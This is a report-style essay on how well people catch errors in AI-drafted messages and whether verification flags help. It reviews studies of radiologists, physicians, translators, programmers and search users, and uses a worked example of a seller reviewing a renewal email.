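In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists judge chest X-rays, a task close to their normal job. The radiologists worked in four conditions: with the image alone, with an AI model's predictions added, with the patient's clinical history added, and with both added. The history included the patient's vital signs and lab results, and the treating doctor's reasons for ordering the X-ray, none of which the AI had. The researchers measured errors by comparing each radiologist's estimate with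 the combined judgement of five experienced chest radiologists, which is a strong standard but not proof of what the patient had.

Giving radiologists the clinical history reduced their average error by 4.0%. Giving them the AI's predictions didn't significantly reduce it, even though the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of them. The radiologists did move their estimates towards the AI's predictions. Confident predictions that a condition was absent made them more accurate, but uncertain predictions made them less accurate.

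Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they treated those predictions and their own judgments as independent evidence, although both were based on the same X-ray. Combining the two correctly would have given an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the AI alone.

In both studies, people gained from information the model lacked, as long as they had it in front of them. The X-ray study also shows that professionals can combine that information badly with the software's output. Time pressure is likely to make this worse. *Unraveling Human-AI Teaming* (2025), a review of research on people working with AI, reports that stress can severely limit people's use of their own knowledge, especially when they must combine several sources quickly.

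### A marketer who went and found the sources

A reviewer doesn't have to know whether a claim is true if she knows where to check. The best example in Todorova's post is a product document that Hema Thanki, a product marketer at Anthropic, prepared for a feature launch. A sales representative wanted something non-technical to give customers. The Slack discussion ran to more than 15 messages and people disagreed about what was needed, so Thanki asked Claude to read the thread and write a one-page summary. Claude produced two pages in about two minutes.

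Thanki then asked Claude, "is everything in this doc factual and correct?" Claude separated the claims it had verified in public documentation from those that were its own framing, and marked the second group for the head of the product to approve. Thanki supplied two official sources, and Claude rewrote one section to match their approved wording. She also noticed that Claude had seen only part of the Slack thread, which had skewed the document, so she pasted in more. After four versions and about 45 minutes, she sent the document to the product lead for review.

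Supplying a source is better than replying "yes, that's right". Other people can check the claim against the source, and doing so can reveal errors that a reviewer relying on memory would have missed. In this case, the source also let Claude correct the doubtful text instead of either keeping it unchanged or deleting it.

"Its own framing" is a vaguer category than "not found". It could cover an opinion about the feature's value, a factual statement without a source, or a loose paraphrase of the documentation. Reviewers need to treat these differently, because a source can settle a factual statement but not whether a feature is worth buying. Claude was also checking its own draft, so it could have repeated its mistakes. The post illustrates a way of working, but readers can't judge from it how reliable the method is, because it doesn't include the number of claims in either group or whether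 the finished document contained errors.

### When the reviewer's memory is wrong

All this assumes that a reviewer who confirms a claim has good grounds for doing so. She may instead misremember it or approve it because it sounds right. Neither experiment tested this, because both put the extra facts on the screen, but the worry is reasonable. A 40% saving sounds realistic for software that speeds up reviews, so the seller can't tell from its plausibility whether anyone measured it.

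As an example with made-up rates, suppose a checker marks 100 claims as not found, and half of them are true, roughly the share in the BART summaries. A reviewer with a good but imperfect memory confirms 45 of the 50 true claims and 15 of the 50 false ones, so a quarter of the 60 claims she sends are false. A reviewer who confirms whatever sounds plausible might approve 45 true claims and 45 false ones, so half of the claims she sends are false, the same share as without flags.

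Reviewers can also miss an error because they remember it from an earlier draft. Suppose the seller read the same 40% figure in last month's AI draft. It would feel familiar when she saw it again, and she would take that as confirmation, even though her memory and the new draft both trace back to a figure that a model made up. Similarly, the radiologists' second mistake was to count two readings of one X-ray as separate evidence.

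She can guard against this by asking herself how she knows. "The buyer told me at lunch last Tuesday" identifies a person and an occasion, unlike "I'm sure I've seen that number." But even a good memory can go out of date. If the hospital has since moved the change to September, the claim is false even though she remembers the lunch accurately. The internal page about the security certificate went out of date in the same way.

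The reviewer needs to be more certain of some claims than others. If the message gives the wrong month for the hospital's own project, the buyer will correct it, but the buyer may rely on a false figure about other customers when deciding whether to renew.

Making reviewers distrust everything they remember would be a mistake. In the X-ray study, showing radiologists the AI's predictions made them less accurate when they had been confident that a condition was absent. A seller who deletes C because of its flag makes a similar error.

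### Who can settle the claim?

A reviewer who knows the answer can settle a flag in seconds, as the seller can with C. Searching the files would waste her time, because that search has already failed. If she notes where the information came from, the next check can find it.

A reviewer who doesn't know whether a claim is true but can find out needs time and a place to look. The seller can ask the marketing team about D. They might have a study that found 25%, and then she can correct the figure and keep the evidence. If the answer will take two days and the email has to go today, she can send it without that sentence. Thanki could also look up what she didn't know in the parts of her document that official sources covered.

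A colleague covering the inbox during the seller's holiday may be able to do neither. He wasn't at the lunch and doesn't know who measured what, so C and D look the same to him. He can pass the claims to someone with the right knowledge or access, or cut them. Asking another colleague who knows equally little would only add a second guess. To handle such cases in Anthropic's marketing review, Claude first works through its flags with the person who requested the review, then refers whatever still needs legal approval to the lawyer responsible for that product.

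He could also turn C into a question. "Are you planning any changes to your records system this spring?" asserts nothing, and the buyer can answer it. That wouldn't work for D, because the buyer knows nothing about the seller's other customers.

A reviewer may find some claims in an email easier to settle than others. The seller knows the answer to C, has to ask about D, and may be unable to settle others at all. Seniority doesn't change this, since a sales director who has never spoken to the hospital can't confirm C. When a team shares one busy inbox, as Albert's does, reviewers will probably see many drafts about customers they have never met. Flags like the one on C will then take longer to settle, unless the software can send each one to the person who spoke to the customer.

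## How well do people catch errors in AI drafts that carry no flags?

People miss many of the errors in unflagged AI drafts. The best measurements come from medicine, not sales. In the study closest to business email, doctors missed about two thirds of the faulty replies that an AI had drafted for their patients. Sellers who use Anthropic's drafting tools have a similar task, because those drafts carry no flags either. Flags are worth adding only if reviewers catch more errors with them than without.

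### Twenty physicians and four planted errors

Biro and colleagues published the study in the journal *npj Digital Medicine* in April 2025, under the title *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*. Two summaries for doctors give its main results: Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* and PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?*

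The researchers recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 sites of a hospital system in the Baltimore-Washington area. In a simulation, each physician went through 18 patient messages, edited the AI's draft replies and sent them. Four of the drafts contained planted errors. The study didn't include a checker, so the right-hand column below is an inference from how checkers work.

| Planted error | What a claim checker could do |
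|---|---|
| A typo in a medication name | Flag it, if the patient's medication list is in the system's data |
| Outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination | Flag it, unless the checker finds the same outdated advice |
| Failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot | Probably nothing, because the draft simply lacks the warning |
| A child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, taken for a stomach bug | Perhaps flag the stomach bug as not found, without naming the real problem |

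At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error (13 to 15, according to the medical reference service epocrates). On average, physicians missed the errors in 66.6% of the faulty drafts, and only one physician corrected all four. Seven to nine physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft without edits.

Afterwards, 75% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were safe to use, 70% that they were accurate and 90% that they were trustworthy. Those opinions fit the 14 sound drafts, but 19 of the 20 physicians had just sent at least one message containing an error, so a reviewer's confidence in a drafting tool is poor evidence that the messages sent are correct.

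The sample is very small, so if 13 of 20 physicians miss an error, the true share among similar physicians could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 82%. The physicians all came from one hospital system, and no real patient depended on their replies. The study tested only four errors, too few to establish which kinds are hardest to spot. It had no group that wrote replies without AI, so it can't show how many of the mistakes came from trusting the draft. A physician who overlooks the signs of a clot when reading a draft might also have overlooked them in the patient's message.

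The two-thirds figure therefore doesn't apply directly to sales email. A seller may do better than the physicians on facts about her own customers, but worse on the invented 40% saving, because the physicians had the training to recognise a wrong answer.

### Errors that consist of missing information

Two of the four planted errors were mainly omissions of important information. A business email can have the same fault. For example, every sentence in the renewal email to the hospital could be true even if the email left out the price increase.

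Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, note that physicians in a planted-error study caught missing information about as often as objective errors. Fox and colleagues found a much larger gap in AI judges. They had eight designs of AI judge score pairs of clinical notes, one sound and one with a single error. Depending on the design, the judges scored the faulty note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered fact, but in only 50% to 63% when it was a missing fact. Guessing would give 50%.

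*From Process to Evidence* (2026) argues that in legal drafting the only way to find a missing authority or fact is to redo the work, because nothing in the draft points to the gap. That is a little too pessimistic when the facts are in a known source. Fox and colleagues had a model list the facts in a doctor's conversation with a patient and then look for each one in the note. Their most sensitive method flagged 36.9% of the notes with a missing fact and falsely flagged 6.2% of the sound notes. A sales team could likewise list what every renewal email must mention. But the method still missed most of the notes with a missing fact, and a checker that reviews only the claims in a draft won't look for missing facts.

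### Low use and heavy editing

Hospitals have used AI drafts long enough to have records of people ignoring or rewriting many of them. These records don't establish that people reviewed the drafts carefully.

*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (Mandal et al., 2025) examined the activity logs of 75 healthcare professionals at a large New York health system between October 2023 and August 2024. The software drafted a reply to every incoming message, and staff could start from the draft or write their own. According to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*, the study covered more than 55,000 messages, and staff chose "Start with Draft" 19.4% of the times they saw a draft.

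Some of the unused drafts were not rejected, because about 80% of the messages got no reply from anyone. Style also mattered, as physicians preferred short drafts and support staff preferred warmer ones. Use rose from 12% to 20% as the hospital refined its instructions to the model. A log of button clicks doesn't record whether staff read a draft or found a mistake in it, or whether the messages they sent using drafts were correct.

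The amount of editing is no better as a measure. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in pilot projects used few drafts and edited nearly all of those before sending. Researchers commonly measured the editing by message length and by edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into another. Correcting the renewal date in the hospital email from 30 to 31 March would change only one character, while replacing "Good morning" with a friendlier opening would change many more and could leave the date wrong.

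In a Dartmouth study, *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), an AI judge compared AI drafts with clinicians' replies and estimated how much a clinician would have to add and delete. The replies came from a set of 146,000 conversations, and clinicians had written them without AI between 2020 and 2024. The researchers used most of the conversations to train models, and their hospital did not let them use the models on live messages. The study therefore offers less evidence about human review than the university's July 2026 announcement, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, suggests by describing the conversations as coming from a portal that uses AI to draft replies.

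By that estimate, the best models would cut a clinician's editing by only 25% to 26%. To compare this with drafts from human experts, Seegmiller and colleagues collected three clinicians' replies to each of 40 messages and treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another. This would have cut the editing by 24%, slightly less than the best AI drafts would. Clinicians answer the same patient differently, so heavy editing doesn't necessarily mean that most of a draft was false.

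Some of the differences concern substance. In the announcement's example, a 32-year-old woman on an acid reflux drug wrote about constant nausea. The AI's draft discussed her diet, while the physician asked whether she might be pregnant. Across the test sets, clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, compared with 2% for small models without special guidance. An editing score does not distinguish adding such a question from changing the tone.

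The physician simulation shows that people can edit a draft and leave its error in place. For each faulty draft, 13 to 15 physicians left the error in, but only 7 to 9 sent the text untouched, so 4 to 8 changed something else. A sales manager who sees that every draft gets edited could easily assume that someone is checking the facts.

### Atlassian's test of polished writing

The workplace software company Atlassian tested whether polished AI writing makes a draft's weaknesses harder to see. It recruited 950 office workers and analysed 903 responses after dropping suspicious ones. The researchers randomly assigned each person to review one of three versions of a proposal for reducing IT help desk requests: unpolished, polished by AI, or polished by AI with the label "Status: Early Draft" and an explicit request for feedback.

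All three contained the same two flaws. The proposal for a self-help website had no plan for getting employees to use the site, and it measured success by site visits instead of help desk requests. Reviewers of the polished version were 22% less likely than reviewers of the unpolished one to notice the first flaw and 15% less likely to notice the second. They were also 18% less willing to give feedback, even though they spent 62% more time on the review.

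The drops are relative, and Atlassian doesn't publish the rates behind them. If 50% of reviewers had noticed the first flaw in the unpolished version, 39% would have noticed it in the polished one. If only 10% had noticed it in the unpolished version, about 8% would have noticed it in the polished one, a difference that hardly matters in practice.

Atlassian concludes that the label "almost entirely negates the effect" of polish. With the label, willingness to criticise returned to the level of the unpolished version, and the share of reviewers who thought the proposal looked finished fell from 37% to 21%. But Atlassian gives no detection rate for the labelled version, so reviewers may have been more willing to comment without noticing more flaws. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the label from that of the request for feedback, because the two came together.

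Atlassian ran this study itself and published it on its own website, and an AI model sorted the reviewers' written answers. The flaws were weaknesses in a plan, not false facts, and the reviewers were judging a colleague's work instead of a message they would send themselves. Atlassian also reports that polish made little difference to managers and to people aged 46 or over. The result gives reason to suspect that people check a neat draft less carefully, but it doesn't measure how many false claims a seller would miss. AI-drafted emails are nearly always neat, so a seller rarely sees the rough writing that might have made her read more carefully.

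### Why approving is easier than checking

Fluent wording may contribute to automation bias, because a confident sentence sounds like something the writer knows to be true. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly. It also describes an experiment in which wrong suggestions misled people even without prose. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first 10 images, which built trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. With a wrong suggestion, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

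Experience helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, more than half of the experts' ratings were still wrong too. The researchers invented the suggestions, so the effect could be larger or smaller with a real product. Even so, plainer drafts alone are unlikely to solve the problem.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a broad review of research on AI risks, concludes that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary "by task, interface, and accountability". It cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 people on the role of effort and attitudes, and that experiment shows how much the task matters.

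In that experiment, reported in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), people checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The screen showed a figure "according to the AI", the table it supposedly came from and the question "Is this correct?" This is easier than reviewing an email, since the participants knew which claim to check and had the evidence in front of them. They caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of errors where the figure came from the wrong year or category, but only 31% when they had to apply the definitions printed on the screen. A seller might similarly notice a mistyped price but accept a support plan that sounds right and doesn't apply to the hospital's contract.

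Half the participants had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's. This extra work made them less likely to reject figures, whether right or wrong. They accepted more wrong figures than the other group but also rejected fewer correct ones, and their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% in the other group.

Participants who liked AI and automation accepted more of the errors. A small bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect. Beck and colleagues suggest that participants may already have been doing their best on a hard task, or that the bonus was too small to matter. Either way, a manager who only urges reviewers to be more careful may see little improvement.

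Time pressure is another likely cause of missed errors. Biro and colleagues mention workload and mental fatigue among the possible reasons the physicians missed errors, and Beck and colleagues cite earlier work in which people stayed closer to an AI's suggestion when they had less time. The physician simulation didn't vary how much time the doctors had, so it can't show how many more errors they would have caught with more time.

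Checking also costs the reviewer time that approving doesn't. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, turns this trade-off into a simple mathematical model. Suppose that a share $q$ of drafts contain an error, that finding an error takes $\kappa$ minutes on average, that repairing it takes $R$ minutes and that sending it costs $c$ minutes later on. The checking time that keeps the total cost lowest is

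$$V^* = \kappa \ln\frac{q}{q^\dagger}, \qquad q^\dagger = \frac{\kappa}{c-R}$$

where $q^\dagger$ is the error rate below which checking doesn't pay. The model assumes at most one important error in each draft and a steady search for it.

Lijo's example uses 5 minutes to find an error, 10 to repair it and 600 to deal with the consequences of sending it, which gives a threshold of 0.85%. If 20% of drafts are faulty, the reviewer should spend about 16 minutes on each, and 0.85% of drafts will go out with an error. If she wrongly believes that only 2% are faulty, she will stop after about 4 minutes and look more productive, but 8.5% of drafts will go out with an error, ten times as many.

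The model also suggests why accountability matters. If an error takes up 600 minutes of the company's time but only 30 of the reviewer's, her own threshold for checking rises to 25%. When 20% of drafts are faulty, checking them would therefore take more of her time than it saves. Even a diligent reviewer who knows that AI makes mistakes has this incentive to skip the checks if somebody else deals with the angry customer.

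These are calculations, not observations of people. Lijo tested the effect of misplaced trust only on AI reviewers, which reviewed briefs containing nine figures each. When he told them the drafter made errors a tenth as often as it did, they checked seven fewer figures per brief than when they knew the true rate, and they let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none.

In this model, a more accurate drafting system doesn't reduce the errors that go out until it is so accurate that checking is no longer worth the time, because up to that point a well-informed reviewer checks for less time as accuracy improves. Making errors quicker to find does reduce the number that go out. If the average search took 1 minute instead of 5, the reviewer in Lijo's example would need about 5 minutes for each draft instead of 16, and the share of drafts going out with an error would fall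 from 0.85% to 0.17%. A flag could shorten the search by marking the sentence to check, if the reviewer then checks it.

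## Do reviewers check the claims that are flagged?

Flags can direct people to real errors, but there is little evidence that people look up a flagged claim before deciding what to do with it. Researchers tend to record only the finished text, or to ask participants how much they trust it. In one of the most realistic experiments, professional translators corrected somewhat more of the serious errors when software had highlighted doubtful words.

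### What counts as checking?

In the hospital email, the checker flags "Your plan includes 24-hour support" (claim B) because the price sheet lists only business-hours support. Four things should then happen, and researchers have to measure each differently.

| Outcome | What the seller does | How a researcher could measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the flag | Sees the mark on "24-hour support" | Track her eyes, or ask her afterwards |
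| Opening the source | Reads the price sheet | Log her clicks |
| Reaching the right verdict | Concludes that the plan doesn't include 24-hour support | Ask her whether the claim is true |
| Fixing the text | Corrects the support hours and everything that depends on them | Compare the sent email with the draft |

Each step can fail even if the others succeed. The seller might open the price sheet and wrongly assume that the hospital has a special deal. Or she might correct the support hours but leave in "so your team will have cover", which is no longer true.

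She can also delete every flagged sentence without checking any of them. This correctly removes B, but it also removes C, the true claim about the new records system. If she checks C by remembering the lunch, she should leave the sentence alone, and the editing log will look the same as if she had ignored the flag. An editing log therefore can't show how often she checks.

Trust ratings measure none of the four outcomes. A seller might say the flags make her trust the email less and then send it unchanged.

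### How often do people open the sources?

People seldom open the sources that AI search tools and chatbots give them. Pew Research Center (2025) analysed the browsing of 900 US adults who had agreed to share it. In March 2025, 58% of them made at least one Google search that produced an AI summary, and they very rarely clicked the sources cited in the summary.

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), which appears to use the same data, reports that people clicked a link in the summary on 1% of visits to pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. They were also more likely to stop browsing after a page with a summary (26% compared with 16%).

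These rates include many searches where the user had little reason to open a source, such as looking up a film's release date. A seller has more reason to check a promise she is about to make to a customer, but she may have many other drafts to read.

Chatbot users opened sources more often, but still infrequently. In a user study of several chatbots, *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) reports that hover and click rates for references were below 25% on every platform. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Participants were mostly satisfied with the answers and often agreed with them without looking at a reference, even when the chatbot's references were less accurate.

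A writer can also cite a source without opening it, so *Seeing to Think?* (2026), a study of 372 people writing essays with an AI assistant, logged interactions with citations separately from additions to the essay. The assistant showed each person about 26 citations, and participants put five or six in their essays on average, however the screen displayed the sources.

The links in these studies were all meant to support an answer. A flag that reports a conflict might give people a stronger reason to look, but the studies didn't test that. Claims marked "not found" have no source to open. A seller who wants to check the invented 40% saving (claim D) has to ask a colleague, and a click log wouldn't record that conversation.

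### Translators working with highlighted errors

Professional translators often correct machine translations, which is similar to reviewing an AI-drafted email. *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether highlighting likely errors helps them. In the main task, 24 professionals corrected translations of social media posts and biomedical abstracts, 12 from English into Italian and 12 from English into Dutch. Another 18 either made the corrections that one set of highlights was based on or judged the finished translations.

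The researchers compared working without highlights with three ways of choosing what to highlight:

- **Human edits:** words that at least two of three other translators had changed.
- **Trained model:** words that a model trained on human error labels considered wrong.
- **Model uncertainty:** words about which the translation model itself was uncertain.

Three translators per language worked in each condition. The table shows how much of the text they changed, counted in characters.

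| Highlights based on | All text changed, Italian | All text changed, Dutch | Highlighted text changed, Italian | Highlighted text changed, Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 5% | 14% | – | – |
| Human edits | 12% | 10% | 37% | 26% |
| Trained model | 16% | 9% | 28% | 24% |
| Model uncertainty | 13% | 11% | 25% | 20% |

Italian translators with highlights changed more than twice as much text as those without, while Dutch translators with highlights changed about a third less. The contrast was consistent across the translators, and Sarti and colleagues suggest that cultural factors may contribute to it. Each group had three people, so personal habits could also explain some of the difference.

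The translators left most of the highlighted text unchanged, even when the highlights were based on other professionals' edits. The counting method explains some of this, because when a translator changed only the ending of a highlighted word, the rest of the word counted as unchanged. The translators may also have checked many highlighted words and found nothing wrong.

To find out whether the highlights caused the edits, the researchers checked how much of the same text translators changed without them. Italian translators changed 18% of the text covered by the human-edit highlights when they couldn't see the highlights and 37% when they could. Dutch translators changed 28% without the highlights and 26% with them, so seeing the highlights didn't make them change more of that text. It did lead them to change less of the unhighlighted text.

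None of the highlights made translators consistently faster. Two thirds of the translators were slower on the biomedical abstracts with highlights than in their own later work without them, taking up to twice as long. The same proportion were faster on the social media posts. Sarti and colleagues suggest that highlighted medical terms took time to look up, while awkward style was quick to fix. In the hospital email, a flag on the 40% saving would probably take longer to deal with than one on a mistyped date.

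The translations improved in every condition, and scores for whole passages differed little between conditions. Highlights helped most clearly with 13 serious errors that the researchers had planted, such as reversed statements and changed numbers. Translators with highlights corrected 16% to 20% more of these errors than translators without highlights.

The highlights based on model uncertainty covered all 13 planted errors in both languages. This test may have been too easy, because people had inserted the errors. A model's uncertainty may be higher for someone else's errors than for its own, and the false claims in an AI-drafted email are mostly the model's own.

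Most translators said the highlights hadn't influenced their editing or helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. One called them "more of an eye distraction". A company that only asked reviewers whether flags were useful could therefore abandon flags that were preventing serious errors. The physicians who trusted faulty drafts erred in the opposite direction. Both cases are reasons to measure errors as well as reviewers' opinions.

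### What a highlight stands for

In the translation study, the trained model's highlights predicted edits no better than those based on model uncertainty. In programming, the choice of highlighting method mattered much more. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues gave 30 programmers at a large US technology company three tasks. In each, the programmers had up to 10 minutes to correct AI-written code that contained mistakes.

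Each programmer did one task without highlights, one with highlights on code the model had given a low probability, and one with highlights on code likely to need editing. To predict the edits, the researchers had six other programmers correct the same code, then highlighted whatever at least four of them had changed. The two methods highlighted almost the same amount of code, about 200 characters in total.

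| Measure | No highlights | Improbable code highlighted | Likely edits highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Highlighted code that programmers changed | – | 26.1% | 64.7% |
| Same code changed by programmers who saw no highlights | – | 23.2% | 46.5% |

Highlighting improbable code had almost no effect on whether programmers changed it. Highlighting the code they were likely to edit had a clear effect, although they often changed that code without highlights too. Programmers were also significantly faster with likely edits highlighted than with improbable code highlighted, but the speed advantage over no highlights was only borderline significant. The differences in tests passed could be due to chance.

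Improbable code often contained no mistake, because other choices, such as a different variable name, would have worked just as well. One participant said of the highlights on improbable code, "it was noise, so I completely ignored it". Highlights on likely edits usually marked real errors, but some participants complained that they didn't explain what was wrong.

The likely-edit highlights were close to a best case, because other programmers had already corrected the same code. A company can't ask six people to correct each email before the reviewer sees it. It could train a model on past edits, but it would need to use only the edits that corrected facts. Sellers also edit emails to sound like themselves, so a model trained on all their edits might highlight a greeting and leave a false renewal date unmarked.

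A useful highlight can also lead to an incomplete repair. In one task, the likely-edit highlights marked a single unwanted zero. Deleting it made the code pass all the tests, but the code still failed in a case that the tests didn't cover. Three of the nine programmers with this highlight submitted code with that fault, compared with three of the ten who had improbable code highlighted and two of the eleven without highlights.

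The mistake was therefore about as common with the highlight as without it, but the programmers who made it with the highlight finished sooner, in 6.8 minutes on average, compared with 9.1 and 7.5. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that these programmers may have relied too much on the highlights, though eight people are too few to establish this. A seller who corrects "24-hour support" but leaves in the promise of cover makes a similar mistake.

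### Flagged sentences in medical summaries

A small study in *CARE* (2026) is closer to the review of emails than studies of code or single words are, because it involved whole sentences of AI-written prose. Its software flags sentences in a medical summary that may be false, and highlights sentences in the original record that the summary may have wrongly left out. Three clinicians, all co-authors of the paper, compared AI-written summaries with the original records and edited the summaries.

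The clinicians edited 51% of the flagged sentences and a similar share of the unflagged ones, so the flags had no noticeable effect on which sentences they edited. The researchers didn't record whether a clinician accepted or rejected each flag. The clinicians may have checked the flagged sentences carefully and found many of them correct, or they may have paid little attention to the flags. They also didn't score the final summaries, so the study can't show whether their edits removed errors.

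The clinicians themselves found 60.3% of the important omissions with the software's help and 50.4% without it. With only three participants, that difference could also be due to chance.

### Highlights that point to support

Some highlights show where an answer has support, which is the opposite of a verification flag. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had AI models highlight the key facts in a question and the parts of their answer that used those facts. A checker would do something similar if it marked in green every claim it had found a source for.

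The researchers asked 63 students to judge whether AI answers to arithmetic and reading questions were correct. Each student judged 10 answers, with up to two minutes for each. Half the answers in the pool were correct. One group saw the answers with highlights, and the other saw the same answers without them.

| Measure | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
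| Correct answers judged correctly | 84% | 79% |
| Wrong answers judged correctly | 55% | 72% |

The highlights made students faster and more likely to accept an answer, whether or not it was right. With highlights, they accepted 45% of the wrong answers, compared with 28% without them. Results varied widely between students, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

Nguyen and colleagues expect highlights to improve overall accuracy in practice, because AI answers are usually correct. Based on the figures in the table, highlights would improve it if more than about three quarters of the answers were correct. But overall accuracy gives equal weight to rejecting a correct answer and accepting a wrong one.

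Suppose reviewers judged 1,000 drafts, 100 of them faulty, as accurately as the students did. With highlights, they would wrongly reject about 140 sound drafts instead of 191, and approve 45 faulty ones instead of 28. They would make fewer mistakes in total but send over 60% more faulty emails.

A green mark would be especially harmful on claim E, the lapsed security certificate. The seller might take the mark as proof that someone had confirmed the certificate, and skip the check that would have shown it had lapsed. The students accepted wrong answers even though the question was on the screen, so a link to the old page might not be enough to protect her.

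### Lower trust isn't better checking

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025), the largest experiment on references and highlighting, measured how much people trusted AI answers. Li and Aral showed 4,927 US adults answers from Google's AI search on nine topics, including inflation and vaccines. Some participants saw plain answers, and others saw the same answers with reference links or coloured highlights. Participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was, and the researchers combined the ratings into a seven-point trust score.

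Reference links raised trust by 0.09 points. Replacing a valid link with a broken or irrelevant one had no detectable effect on trust. Highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points. Participants in the highlighting group trusted an answer 0.34 points less when it had only orange highlights than when it had both orange and green ones.

Green meant that Google had found content similar to the statement. Orange meant that it had found content "likely different from the statement, or it didn't find relevant content". Orange therefore covered both claims that were possibly contradicted and claims for which Google found nothing relevant, which call for different responses from a reviewer.

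The researchers highlighted claims in orange if they had found conflicting evidence online, so some loss of trust may have been justified. But they didn't ask participants which claims were true, so it's unclear whether participants doubted the right sentences or became suspicious of the whole answer.

People who saw highlights spent about five seconds less on each question than people who saw plain answers. That doesn't look like careful checking, although they had no links to open. People who saw references spent about six seconds more per question, but most of the extra time was on the first three. Li and Aral found no evidence that the extra attention helped participants notice an invalid link. If sellers behave the same way, a test of a few emails would overestimate how long they keep looking at sources.

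A smaller experiment gives more hope that plain statements about missing evidence can help. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed 21 online workers pairs of AI answers, one better than the other, and asked which they trusted more. The workers then read a truthful note about each answer and chose again. Some notes warned that an answer had "no traceable origin". Workers preferred the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons before reading the notes and 165 after.

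This comes closer to measuring a correct verdict, because one answer really was better. But six of the workers made 180 of the 300 comparisons, and choosing between two answers is easier than deciding whether one claim is true. Every note that reported missing sources was about the weaker answer. A seller can't rely on that pattern, because claim C is true but has no source.

### A reviewer who knows the customer

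The translation study is the best guide to how the seller might deal with claim B, provided the flag shows her the relevant line of the price sheet, because the translators also had the original text beside the version they were correcting. The seller may catch more serious errors with such flags, but the study gives no reason to expect that she will finish sooner. The programmers could run tests and see at once whether a correction worked, whereas the seller may not learn that she made the wrong change until the hospital complains.

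The seller's response to C is harder to predict. Some workers in *Trust Me on This* dismissed or overlooked the notes when they felt sure of their own knowledge. The seller should do the same with the note on C, because the buyer told her about the new records system. Łajewska and Balog didn't measure what the workers knew, so they can't say whether the workers' confidence was justified.

None of these experiments gave participants private facts that could prove a flag wrong. In the studies of house prices and X-rays, people used facts that the software lacked, but the software didn't challenge those facts. A "not found" flag might prompt the seller to remember the lunch, or to delete a sentence she would otherwise have kept.

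Her knowledge of the hospital doesn't help her check claim D, because the 40% saving is about other customers. If most of the "not found" flags she sees are on true claims like C, she may start to ignore them all. The programmer who called the highlights noise started ignoring them within 10 minutes.

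## How many claims should be flagged?

A checker should flag only as many claims as reviewers will check. If it flags too many, reviewers may skip real errors along with false alarms. If it flags too few, more errors go unflagged, and reviewers may assume the unflagged text has been verified. The right number depends on how people respond to frequent flags, and most of the evidence on that comes from hospitals and software development.

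### When fewer flags catch more errors

In this invented example, a sales team's AI drafts 200 emails with five claims each, and 30 of the 1,000 claims are false. The team can run its checker at a sensitive setting or a strict one.

| | Sensitive | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| False claims flagged | 24 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
| True claims flagged | 97 of 970 | 19 of 970 |
| Total flags | 121 | 34 |
| Flags that mark a real error | 20% | 44% |
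| Flags that reviewers check | 40% | 80% |
| Errors caught | about 10 | 12 |

Reviewers catch more errors with 27 checks under the strict setting than with 48 under the sensitive one. This assumes that they pick which flags to check at random, and that checking a false claim always reveals that it is false.

The result depends on the checking rates. If reviewers check a share $a$ of the sensitive flags and a share $b$ of the strict ones, the sensitive setting catches more errors when

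$$24a > 15b, \quad \text{or} \quad a > 0.625\,b.$$

| Share of sensitive flags checked | Errors caught | Share of strict flags that reviewers must check to catch as many |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.8 | 32% |
| 40% | 9.6 | 64% |
| 50% | 12 | 80% |
| 62.5% | 15 | 100% |

If reviewers check 80% of the strict setting's flags, the sensitive setting catches more errors once they check more than half of its flags. Above 62.5%, it catches more even if they check every strict flag, because the strict setting flags only 15 errors in total. It also catches more whenever reviewers check the same share of flags at both settings. The case for fewer flags therefore depends on reviewers checking a smaller share when there are more of them.

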